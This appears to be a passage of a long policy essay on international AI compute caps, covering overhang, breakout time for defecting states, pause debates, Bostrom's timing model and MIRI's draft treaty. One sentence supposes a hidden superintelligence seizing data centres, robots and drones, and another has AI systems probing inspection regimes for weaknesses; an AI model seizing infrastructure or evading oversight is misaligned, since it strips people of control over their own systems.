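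They also argue that hidden projects don't benefit from growth in lawful compute, which seems right. Under the 5x rule, an explosion that takes a year would take 25 years with a hundredth of the compute. That fits their estimate, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that a hidden project would need more than a decade. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another.

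Forethought's argument is mainly about a party that turns its lawful chips to forbidden research. Such a party has to fool the inspectors or act before they can stop it, and it doesn't need to divert much. In 2040 the United States would own about 3,500 times as much compute as the world had in 2030. If it secretly diverted 1% of that, it would have 35 times the world's 2030 compute, enough to shorten a one-year intelligence explosion to a month. Forethought also worries that a defector could set millions of expert-level AI systems to finding weaknesses in the inspection system. The other side could use its own systems to find and fix them first, and nobody knows who would have the advantage.

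The AI Futures Project acknowledges the dry-tinder problem and says that a version of its plan could deal with it by limiting compute instead of algorithms, and that this version would be easier to enforce.

### Could an explosion really take a day?

Some research takes time no matter how many chips are available. A reader of Forethought's post gives the example of a task whose results arrive a week after each attempt, so nobody can learn from the first attempt on the first day. Compressing a year into a day would require getting around nearly every such delay on the first try.

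Even a few unavoidable delays limit how much extra compute can speed up an explosion. Suppose that a tenth of a year-long explosion, about 37 days, consists of steps that extra compute can't shorten. Speeding up everything else 25x cuts the total to 50 days, and speeding it up 625x cuts it only to 37. In this example, compute added after 2033 saves little more time, so the prize for cheating would level off instead of growing throughout the decade.

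Training may be one of these slow steps. Another reader of the post argues that current language models learn difficult new skills only when developers retrain them, and that this takes much longer than generating text or ideas. A system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person would still have to wait for its next round of training to learn such skills. More chips can shorten some training runs, but not the time it takes to gather data or to learn from one generation of models what to teach the next.

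A shortage of compute could prevent an explosion altogether, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model. If efficiency and experimental compute had been growing at the same rate, putting 100 times as much compute into experiments would eventually make methods about 100 times as efficient. A defector would gain a great deal, but its progress would then slow.

Forethought concludes that if a shortage of compute is preventing an explosion, building 10,000 times as much could cause one that would never have happened otherwise. Evidence that research is short of compute therefore suggests that a breakout is less likely today, but doesn't show that one would be unlikely in 2040. Delays that no amount of compute can remove are a better reason to doubt the 600x figure.

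### What would the winner get?

All of Forethought's multipliers measure speed, and getting superintelligence 600 times sooner does not make it worth 600 times as much to a government. A faster intelligence explosion mainly makes a breach more likely to succeed, so further speed adds little once success is nearly certain.

The value of success could grow for other reasons. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, notes that American output grows by more than 80% a year from 2033 to 2039. Seven years at 80% would make the economy about 60 times larger. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that a hidden superintelligence could seize some of the data centres, robots and drones already available under Plan A, whereas without them it would have to build its own and might be noticed. In that case, a breakout in 2040 would yield much more usable power than one in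 2030.

However, the same growth makes compliance more valuable. In the scenario described by Astral Codex Ten, every American receives a dividend of $25,000 in 2033, rising to $1.6 million in 2035. A government might hesitate to risk that by cheating for a larger share. This hesitation would strengthen the deal if governments mostly want prosperity, but much less if they want power over one another, since the other side would be getting rich too.

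The prize also shrinks if the winner can't control what it builds. An intelligence explosion that is already 99% likely to cause extinction is worth almost nothing to whoever starts it, and Forethought concedes that making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. Forethought worries more about the case where the risk without a deal is 10%, because a much faster explosion could raise that risk sharply.

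Under the earlier test, cheating is worthwhile if U × (1 − D) × W is more than 1, where U is the value of winning compared with continued cooperation, D is the chance of catastrophe and W is the chance of winning. Speed raises both W and D. In an invented example, U is 1.5, and when the deal begins W is 60% and D is 10%. The result is 0.81, so cheating isn't worthwhile. A few years later, W is 95% and D is 20%, which gives 1.14, so cheating has become worthwhile. If D then rose to 40%, the result would be 0.9 even if victory were certain. The prize can therefore grow for some years and then shrink, as long as governments see the danger growing.

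Fear of catastrophe may not prevent smaller breaches. In the discussion of the plan, one participant argued that each country can always gain an advantage by building AI slightly more powerful than would be best for everyone. If the two countries thought AI very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, but they would then be tempted to exceed it. Another participant replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them. A modest breach offers a smaller prize than superintelligence, but it carries less risk of disaster and would take very little time with a large stock of idle compute.

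## How does this differ from the argument that pauses cause a sudden jump?

A better-known objection to restricting AI also starts with chips and methods accumulating under a limit, but it concerns what happens when the limit ends. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In a debate later that year, even people who thought AI might destroy the world disagreed about whether a pause would help. Several opposed one partly because they expected a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

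### The jump argument

A pause on large training runs might slow the search for better methods a little, since researchers would have fewer large systems to test ideas on, but chip makers would keep improving their chips as before. When the pause ended, every company would rush to use the better chips and methods, and progress that would otherwise have taken years would arrive almost at once.

Opponents of a pause consider a sudden jump more dangerous than steady progress because developers make AI safe largely by trial and error. They watch how a system behaves, choose a correction and check whether it worked. If each system is only slightly stronger than the last, they can do this at every step and use the previous generation, whose faults they know, to help test the next. After a jump, their experience would come from a much weaker system than the one they had to make safe.

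Estimates of the jump vary enormously. The performance of graphics chips per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much performance after a ten-year pause. One participant in a later discussion estimated a jump of about 32,000x after a pause of only three years, by multiplying 64x for chips, 64x for methods and 8x for bigger budgets.

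The figure for chips looks much too high. Doubling every two and a half years gives only 2.3x in three years. For methods, I used the range that seemed the best guide to progress under a compute cap, 1.6x to 5x a year, which gives 4x to 125x. With the same 8x for budgets, the total is 75x to 2,300x. Even the low end is about as large as the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### A jump for everyone or a lead for one

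The breakout argument is the one made in the previous sections, that accumulated chips and methods tempt a party to break a cap. It is easy to confuse with the jump argument because both are about overhang.

| | Jump argument | Breakout argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves | All developers | One party |
| When | When the limit ends, often on an announced date | While the limit is in force, at a time the party chooses |
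| What goes wrong | AI improves too fast for developers to make it safe | One party gains a lead that the others can't answer |
| If AI turns out to be easy to make safe | Little harm | The lead still matters |

Either harm can occur without the other. If two countries lifted a limit on the same day and advanced equally fast, neither would gain on the other, but both might build systems they couldn't control. A defector might instead advance at the normal pace for a year. That progress wouldn't be sudden, but it might give the defector a harmful lead if the other side noticed nothing for eleven months.

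A breakout by one country can also cause a sudden jump everywhere. AI Impacts lists several ways a ceiling on training compute might suddenly disappear. A law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a "Sputnik moment" that made it fear a foreign rival. Discovering a breach could easily be such a moment. The other parties would then restart with everything they had accumulated, on a date nobody had prepared for.

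Part of the 2023 debate was about a case between the two, in which some countries pause and others never agree to pause. The countries that never agreed aren't breaking a promise and can work openly. As they catch up, the pausing countries come under pressure to lift their limits quickly, which makes a careful, gradual exit harder.

### How much catching up does each argument require?

AI Impacts compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. Suppose AI would normally advance by one unit a year, and a pause stops progress for five years. In the catch-up model, developers quickly gain the five missing units and return to the curve they would have followed without a pause. In the other model, progress resumes at the old rate, and developers stay five years behind that curve.

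AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere in between but doesn't know where. It suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a system trained with the same amount of compute in 2018 would have been. If the gap is small, compute alone could bring developers most of the way back to the curve, but if it is large, they would first have to make up for years of missing research.

Developers would probably not catch up fully after a pause. Selling AI pays for more training, and people who use it generate data that developers can learn from. Success also attracts researchers, and better AI tools speed up their work. A pause would weaken all of these, in addition to blocking large training runs.

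The jump argument depends on something fairly close to the catch-up model. If progress simply resumes at its old rate, there is no jump.

That result would also be a problem for the breakout argument. If a defector could only advance at the old rate, breakout time would be the same in year ten as on the day of signing, and a cap would not weaken with age. But a little catching up is enough to change this. Suppose a lead of one unit is decisive, and the other side takes nine months to discover a breach and respond. At the old rate, breakout takes twelve months, so the other side has three months to spare. If accumulated chips let a defector advance a third faster, breakout takes nine months, leaving no time to spare.

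If all developers progressed a third faster than the old trend after a five-year pause, they would take fifteen years to catch up with it, which hardly anyone would call a sudden jump. So the fact that technologies do not jump after pauses is weak evidence that a cap is stable.

The two models also differ in what happens to a country that kept its promise. In the catch-up model, a country that discovers a breach late can also return to the curve quickly, so the defector must use its lead soon. If progress instead resumes at the old rate, the defector advances slowly, but a country that starts a year later stays a year behind. Faster catch-up therefore shortens breakout time and may also shorten the defector's lead. It makes cheating more attractive mainly if a brief lead is enough to do lasting damage.

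### Limits that never end, and limits that end slowly

The jump argument does not apply to a permanent limit, because nobody ever lifts it. The breakout argument applies more strongly, because chips and methods have longer to accumulate. In Gan's model, a fixed end date deters cheating late in a pause, because the leader restarts before the follower can catch up. A permanent limit has no end date and so lacks this deterrent.

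Several participants in the 2023 debate doubted that a limit could be permanent, since people may eventually be able to train dangerous systems on laptops. Governments would then have to ban weaker and weaker computers or accept that the limit had failed.

A common remedy for the jump is to lift the limit in stages. AI Impacts recommends thinking about what will follow a limit before adopting it, and prefers safety audits or a gradually rising limit to one that ends all at once. Suppose a five-year pause has left developers able to train with 1,000 times the permitted compute. Governments then raise the limit tenfold each year, while chip stocks grow 3.3x a year and methods stay the same.

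| Years since lifting began | Permitted compute, relative to the pause | Possible compute, relative to what is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 330 |
| 2 | 100 | 109 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 36 |

Developers can now study each new generation before they build the next, which answers much of the jump argument. But a party that breaks the schedule after a year can still use 330 times the permitted compute. If governments raised the limit only 3.3 times a year, that ratio would never fall.

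Gradual lifting helps a little against a breakout. Lawful developers stay in practice and could respond faster, and a country has less reason to steal a capability it will soon be allowed to build. But the 2023 opponents doubted that governments would manage a careful schedule. They also pointed out that the computing power available to lawful developers would grow faster during even a gradual exit than without a pause.

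### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for precedents in 135 entries from a database of technologies' costs and production and in 21 case studies of technological progress, several hundred graphs in all. A technology counted only if it showed a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, and the rapid growth had to come from better inputs.

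The search found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped improving in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry to other purposes. Someone broke the record in 1947, but significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car first set the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. The record rose very quickly for two years, came close to the old trend and then stalled again.

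Other graphs show progress slowing and then speeding up, but for technical reasons rather than because of a pause. Progress in optical cables slowed because engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation of cables would work, and then it caught up. Progress in particle accelerators alternated between slow and fast as physicists exhausted one design and invented another.

AI Impacts also considered alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. There are no good data on production costs before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

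Nuclear power is a less direct comparison. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. People who want looser rules hope to bring construction costs back down to their 1960s level, about a tenth of today's. They do not predict that costs would fall much further, to where the old trend would have taken them by now.

Readers of the search suggested another case, the US Navy between the world wars. The 1922 Washington treaty restricted battleships, and aircraft improved greatly while the great powers built few large ships. By one reader's count, the American fleet grew from the equivalent of about 7 large aircraft carriers at the start of World War II to 61 by 1945.

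The researcher behind the search then found figures for total naval tonnage that seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers. He later decided the figures were unreliable because they did not separate warships from supply ships, and some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. In any case, countries build warships mainly because of the threats they face. The United States would have built many in a war with Japan even without a treaty.

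### What does the search tell us?

The negative result counts against the jump argument, though perhaps less than it first appears. Governments rarely stop a technology completely and then lift every restriction, so there were few cases in which a jump could have happened. AI Impacts thinks this partly explains the result. Bans tend to outlast their original deadlines, and some restrictions usually remain after a ban ends. For example, American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Scientists have since relaxed some of the rules, but they are still tighter than before the halt.

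If AI restrictions lasted in the same way, the jump would be less likely but the cap would have more time to weaken.

AI could also differ from other technologies. A reader told AI Impacts that progress in many technologies is limited mainly by research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. If progress in AI is limited mainly by computing power, AI could have an overhang where the others did not, because chips would keep getting cheaper during the pause.

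The search has little bearing on the breakout argument because it covered the best performance anyone had achieved, not whether one party could break a shared restriction and get ahead of the rest. The naval treaties are better evidence. Italy understated the weight of its ships, Britain exploited a loophole and Japan eventually left. The United States still outbuilt Japan during the war because it had far more industry and several years to use it. This suggests that the size of the response matters as well as the defector's head start, but AI might leave much less time to respond.

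### Would chips keep accumulating?

AI Impacts doubts that chips would improve as fast during a pause as they did before. AI companies are among the largest buyers of graphics chips and the only buyers of Google's specialised AI chips. If they bought fewer, manufacturers would have less reason to develop better ones. Students might also choose other careers, and rebuilding a skilled workforce after a pause would take longer than bringing investors back.

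This reply applies to both arguments, since having fewer chips makes the jump smaller and the breakout slower. It may also explain why the land speed record was the closest match in the search. Record-breaking cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the engines kept improving even though the cars did not.

A ban on nearly all AI might make demand for chips collapse. If governments banned only the largest training runs, some demand would remain because permitted systems would still need chips. Under a cap between rival states, a government that fears a rival will break the cap also has a reason to subsidise chips, even if its companies can't use them profitably, because it would need them to respond.

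### Would a jump outweigh the benefit of waiting?

Defenders of a pause also reply that the jump, if it happens, counts against pausing only if its harm outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Developers may need a while to use the accumulated chips, since they still have to do some steps in order. Suppose the final stretch to dangerous AI would take two years without a pause, but only one year after a five-year pause. Safety researchers would then lose a year of work with the strongest systems and gain five years with weaker ones. The pause would leave them worse off only if the lost year was worth more than the five they gained.

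Some opponents would accept those odds. They think most safety research before GPT-3 was misguided because researchers had no general AI system to study. The comparison with that period is less persuasive now, since researchers during a pause would have far stronger systems to study than anyone had in 2020.

The same calculation doesn't apply to the breakout argument. Five more years of safety research could make a later race less deadly, but the extra time would help a country notice a breach sooner only if governments spent some of it improving inspection. The delays that keep developers from using an overhang quickly would also slow a breakout, because a defector would face many of them.

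### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since waiting allows safety research to continue but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. In one of his simpler models, the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

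Here p₀ is the risk that launching immediately would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. Bostrom sets m₀, the average person's yearly risk of death before superintelligence, at 1/40, and m₁, the yearly risk after a successful launch, at 1/1,400. If the initial risk is 50% and research reduces it by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19%.

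The formula leaves out overhang, but we can add it roughly by assuming that accumulated chips cancel part of each year's safety gain. If they cancelled half of it, the risk would fall by 5% a year and the best delay would still be 8.8 years. If the risk fell by only 2% a year, the best choice would be to launch at once. In this simple model, waiting is therefore worthwhile unless overhang cancels most of the benefit of safety research.

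Bostrom prefers a more detailed model in which safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet fully deployed it. Studying the real system lets them make very rapid progress for some weeks or months, and progress stays fast for about another year before it slows. In many of his scenarios, the best pause comes at this stage and lasts from a few months to a few years. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach this stage quickly and then take time before full deployment.

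A short pause would also limit overhang. If chip stocks grew 3.3x a year, they would grow only 1.8x in six months, compared with nearly 400x in five years. But the parties would be pausing just when a breakout was most valuable. The dangerous system would already be built, so a defector might only need to deploy it, which could take much less time than training one.

Bostrom lists the two dangers separately among the ways a pause could go wrong. In one, chips and methods accumulate during the pause and cause explosive progress when it ends. In the other, an international agreement creates a prisoner's dilemma in which some parties cheat or accusations of cheating lead to conflict. He does not estimate how likely either danger is or consider how this overhang of chips and methods would affect the temptation to cheat.

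He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead to take extra precautions. This requires no agreement that could be broken, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is currently only a few months, so the pause would be short. He suggests that if the United States and China were level, they might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

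Much of the criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns its ethics. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that it counts only the interests of people alive today and ignores whether they consent to the risk. He also thinks Bostrom can too easily disown the conclusion by saying he was only exploring one moral view. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader expected people to quote it in favour of going faster. Bostrom replied that he would not defend its moral view as the correct one, but thought it could form part of a more plausible one.

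Another reader answered the overhang objection by arguing that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and that governments would lift it only once they agreed that AI was safe. On this view, an overhang would show that the pause had failed. If governments could achieve such a pause, it would answer the jump argument and keep breakout time from shrinking further. But it would not lengthen breakout time, because the chips and methods that existed when the agreement was signed would still exist.

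## Can the cap be lowered fast enough to keep pace?

If governments can't stop researchers from finding better training methods, governments could lower the cap as methods improve. Once developers needed only a tenth of the computation to get the same result, regulators would cut a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²³, and the strongest lawful system would be no more capable than before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a falling cap in March 2023, when others were calling for a six-month pause. In his TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he asked governments to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and to lower the cap over the coming years as training became more efficient. He gave no starting figure or schedule. He wanted the moratorium on large training runs to be "indefinite and worldwide", according to DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to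 destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. That November, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) called for hard national and international limits, verified by security features in the hardware.

By November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from MIRI's team, had set out thresholds and a procedure for changing them.

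| Training computation | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training for an existing system | Banned |

The ban starts slightly below the training compute of some models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). MIRI's team wanted a safety margin to cover both its uncertainty about where danger begins and any improvements in methods before the treaty took effect. If methods become 3x more efficient each year, as the team assumes, a training run at the limit would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. The team doesn't regard DeepSeek-V3 as dangerous, but nobody can say how much of the margin would be left.

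### How fast would the cap have to fall?

To keep permitted capability constant, the parties must divide the cap each year by that year's gain in algorithmic efficiency:

cap after *t* years = 10²⁴ / gᵗ

Here *g* is the yearly gain. The table shows how long the cap would take to fall to 10²² FLOP, about what 16 H100 chips can do in a week, and then to what a single H100 can do in a week.

| Yearly gain | Years until a week on 16 H100s | Years until a week on one H100 |
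|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 9.8 | 15.7 |
| 3x | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 5x | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 16x | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 60x | 1.1 | 1.8 |

If the parties lowered the cap by 1.6x to 5x a year, the range that seemed the best guide to progress under a compute cap, it would reach 10²² FLOP in three to ten years.

These rates can't continue indefinitely. If the cap fell by a factor of five each year, it would be about 10¹⁷ FLOP after a decade, which one H100 could perform in under two minutes. It is hard to believe that any method could reproduce the results of a 10²⁴ FLOP run with so little compute, so progress would presumably slow well before then. But the parties wouldn't know in advance when it would slow.

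Dividing the cap by the full gain may also be too strict. If a new method saves less computation in small runs than in large ones, as the experiments on the Transformer suggest, the method helps less under the lowered cap, and lawful systems get weaker. But each cut would also give researchers more reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

Lowering the cap on new training runs doesn't affect models that already exist. MIRI's team estimates that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft's limit on further training of these models would have to fall too. That limit starts ten times lower than the cap on new runs, so if both fell at the same rate, it would reach 10²² FLOP in half the time.

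### Enforcement at the scale of a few chips

The draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, from monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster that size would take two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, too slow to be a practical way to break the ban. But if methods improved 3x a year, the same cluster could reach the same capability in eight months after one year of progress, and in 27 days after three years. To prevent this, the parties would have to shrink the exemption at the same pace, to about five chips after one year and less than one after three.

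Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. MIRI's team thinks inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, because of its size and power use, and probably one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. By the draft's figures, on the day of signing it takes about 390 H100s to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. With methods improving 3x a year, fewer than 100 would be enough after about fifteen months.

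Inspectors would then have to rely less on satellites and more on sales records, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers. Under the draft treaty, they could also make surprise visits to suspected sites, but no more than 20 a year in any one country unless the United States and China agreed to raise the limit. Both governments would have to approve each visit, including those on their own territory. Twenty visits might be enough for a country with a handful of suspicious data centres, but not for one with thousands of offices that could each hold a few chips.

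Eventually, ordinary computers would be powerful enough to exceed the cap. MIRI's team doubts that governments could monitor them all and thinks it would be wrong to try. This is one reason its draft also bans research into better methods.

### Who may change the number?

In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the FLOP limits immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and each would have a veto.

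MIRI's team points out that requiring both governments to agree to any change protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it makes them just as hard to tighten. If the governments disagree, the old cap stays in force while better methods allow more capability under it, so a government that wants a looser cap only has to withhold its consent.

A treaty could reverse the default, so that the cap fell by a set factor every year unless both governments voted to stop it. But the right factor is hard to choose in advance. If they chose 3x and methods improved 1.6x a year, the cap would be 23 times too low after five years. If methods improved 5x a year, it would be 13 times too high.

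The technical body could correct the schedule by testing lawful systems to see how much capability a given number of FLOP now yields. But runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods from an approved list, so these tests would miss methods discovered in secret. The draft also provides for a full review every three years, but methods would become 27 times as efficient between reviews if their efficiency tripled each year. MIRI's team accepts that reviews may need to be more frequent.

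The European Union already has a procedure for adjusting a compute threshold. Under its AI Act, developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess its risks, test it for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents (Digital Magazin, *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*). The threshold triggers these duties but does not cap how much compute developers may use.

The Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware become more efficient. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three months. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, an emergency change lapses if nobody acts.

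The EU can use an easier procedure to update its threshold because less depends on it than on a cap. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue that a compute threshold should be a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, and that it needs an updating mechanism. Digital Magazin objects that an efficient model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it. In the EU, such a model would escape some tests and reports, but under a cap anyone could lawfully build it despite the danger.

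Regulators may also want to raise a threshold of this kind. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and as more developers pass 10²⁵, a regulator who wants to examine only the most advanced models has to raise the threshold. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, later vetoed by the governor, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million worth of computation. As chips got cheaper, more models of a given size would have fallen below the $100 million threshold each year, and the bill would no longer have covered them.

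The American federal threshold, also 10²⁶ FLOP, lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, although Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the EU did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. These examples suggest that governments find it easier to delay or drop even fairly light rules than to keep tightening them.

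### Why breakout time would still shrink

If the parties lower the cap exactly as fast as methods improve, the strongest lawful system stays equally capable, just as it would under a cap on tested capability. But a party that breaks the cap can use all its chips and the newest methods. In the earlier example with 100,000 H100s, two years of progress at 3x a year cut a forbidden run from 145 days to 16, and lowering the cap would not have changed that.

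A lower cap could still delay the research before the final run, because a defector would start with weaker AI systems and less experience with large training runs. But the parties would have to keep making lawful systems weaker to hold breakout time constant this way.

We can estimate how much further the cap must fall with an invented example. Suppose dangerous capability is four orders of magnitude of effective compute above the cap, and a defector's research covers two of them a year. Breakout then takes two years. If the defector's research becomes twice as fast, the gap must grow to eight orders of magnitude to keep breakout at two years. The parties therefore have to lower the cap by another factor of 10,000, in addition to the cuts that offset better algorithms.

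In Gan's model, research speed doubles when compute quadruples. Compute takes six years to quadruple if chip stocks grow tenfold per decade, but only fourteen months if they grow 3.3x a year. In the second case, a cap lowered to keep pace would soon be too low to allow any useful training. The draft treaty therefore also lets the Executive Council limit annual chip production, with the stated aim of preventing a rapid breakout.

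### Setting the limit by breakout time

Another proposal, from September 2026, bases the limit on breakout time. The parties would choose a limit under which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to build dangerous AI, meaning AI that could improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack. The aim is to be confident of at least one year's warning, as in the Iran deal, and the extra time allows for error.

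The parties could lengthen breakout time by allowing only weaker systems or fewer chips. As a rough illustration, the proposal suggests that allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 might leave the same breakout time as allowing a weaker model, Anthropic's Fable 5.0, with twice as many chips.

The authority in charge would also tighten the limit when methods leaked. Suppose the best permitted model is 20% more powerful than the one before it, and someone publishes a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient. The authority would then consider ordering the destruction of the better model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a return to the weaker model. If someone instead released a forbidden model for anyone to download, nobody could recall it, so the authority would reduce the number of chips each party may hold.

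The proposal's author thinks AI may be only one to two years from improving itself without human help, so the limit would probably have to be below the best systems of late 2026. The author leans towards destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But destroying private models can only set developers back to the best model that anyone can download, which the proposal puts six to eight months behind the leaders. That would leave about 18 to 32 months before AI could improve itself, so restrictions on chips might have to provide any further time needed.

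This proposal directly targets the warning time that makes an agreement stable, whereas a FLOP limit can stay fixed while that time runs out. But nobody can measure breakout time without letting someone break out, and estimates vary a lot. In Gan's model, a follower needs anywhere from 4.4 to 12 months to close the same six-month gap, depending on how good its own research is. In the example with 100,000 chips, raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 1.6x to 5x a year shortens the training run after two years from 57 days to 6. A margin that allows for a threefold error, such as a three-year estimate that turns out to be one year, may therefore be too small.

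Each side would also have a reason to argue for the estimate of breakout time that suited it. In a practical treaty, negotiators would probably use breakout time to choose the limits but write them in FLOP and chips, which inspectors can check. The Iran deal worked this way. The goal was a breakout time of one year, and the text set limits on centrifuges and uranium.

Inspectors would find it harder to confirm that a developer had destroyed a model. Weights are computer files, so a developer could secretly keep a copy. If one party kept a copy and the other complied, the cheater would start its breakout from a better system than any its rival still had.

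### Who loses when the limit tightens?

How much a cut to the FLOP cap harms developers depends on the rules around it. If the cut only offsets better methods, and developers may use those methods, they can keep training systems as good as before. But if developers may use only the methods on MIRI's approved list, a cut in response to illicit research would make new lawful systems weaker, penalizing developers who complied for someone else's breach. A limit set by breakout time could go further and outlaw systems that companies already sell and customers use.

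Cuts would also hurt some parties more than others. Suppose one country's methods improve 3x in a year and another's only 1.6x. If the cap falls by 3x, the first country can still train systems as good as before, but the second country's largest lawful run has only about half the effective compute it had a year earlier. Destroying models also hurts parties unevenly. When a leak forces the leader to give up its best model, a rival whose best model is one step weaker loses nothing, so it might have a reason to cause the leak.

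Governments have accepted deep cuts in weapons before. The Washington naval treaty required them to scrap dozens of large warships, and a 1991 treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. But negotiators had settled those limits before anyone signed. A falling cap would force governments to renegotiate repeatedly, and a country that expected to lose from the next cut might break out of the agreement before the cut took effect, like the declining state in Powell's theory.

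Countries outside the Executive Council wouldn't have a vote on the new limits. Under the draft treaty, they could leave after a year's notice, but they would have to surrender or disable their large chip clusters and their equipment for making advanced chips.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more hopeful precedent, since its members tightened it several times during the 1990s. They could do so partly because industry had found substitutes for the banned chemicals. A lower AI cap would be similarly easy to accept if better methods let developers build equally good systems with less computation, but much harder if it required them to give up capability.

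### What would an indefinite limit require of governments?

In the 2023 debate over an AI pause, one opponent argued that enforcing an indefinite limit would require something close to a global police state. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress could return them to their old price within about a decade. Better algorithms would reduce the cost of training further, and many of them come from small experiments and public papers. To stop that research, governments would have to monitor researchers worldwide and restrict what would normally count as free speech.

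The same opponent estimated, from the computing power of the human brain, that about 10²⁴ FLOP should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. MIRI's team later chose that amount as its limit. If the estimate is right, a fixed cap at that level would eventually permit human-level AI, and only a falling cap could prevent it.

The opponent also compared AI with tax havens. Governments have tried repeatedly to agree on a minimum tax on capital, but some countries still undercut the others to attract money. A country that developed advanced AI might gain far more than a tax haven does. The opponent concluded, with some uncertainty, that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a world government with intrusive surveillance.

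One critic replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted a police state. If so, tyranny is less likely, but the cap won't last any longer. MIRI's team concedes that governments could abuse its proposed controls but thinks that building superintelligence is more likely to lead to tyranny, because it could give a handful of people unrivalled power. The team also notes that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

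How soon governments would need such intrusive powers depends mainly on how fast algorithms improve. The cap would have to forbid a week's training on a single H100 after nearly sixteen years if algorithms improved 1.6x a year, but after less than five if they improved 5x a year. A ten-year cap might therefore be enforceable without searching homes and small offices if progress were slow, but probably not if it were fast.

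Other supporters of a pause would settle for much less than an indefinite one. One said that even a one-year pause would substantially improve humanity's chances, and expected people to use the difficulty of pausing forever as an excuse for not pausing at all. Over one year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall only to between 2 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Even the lower figure would take 16 H100s nearly five months to reach.
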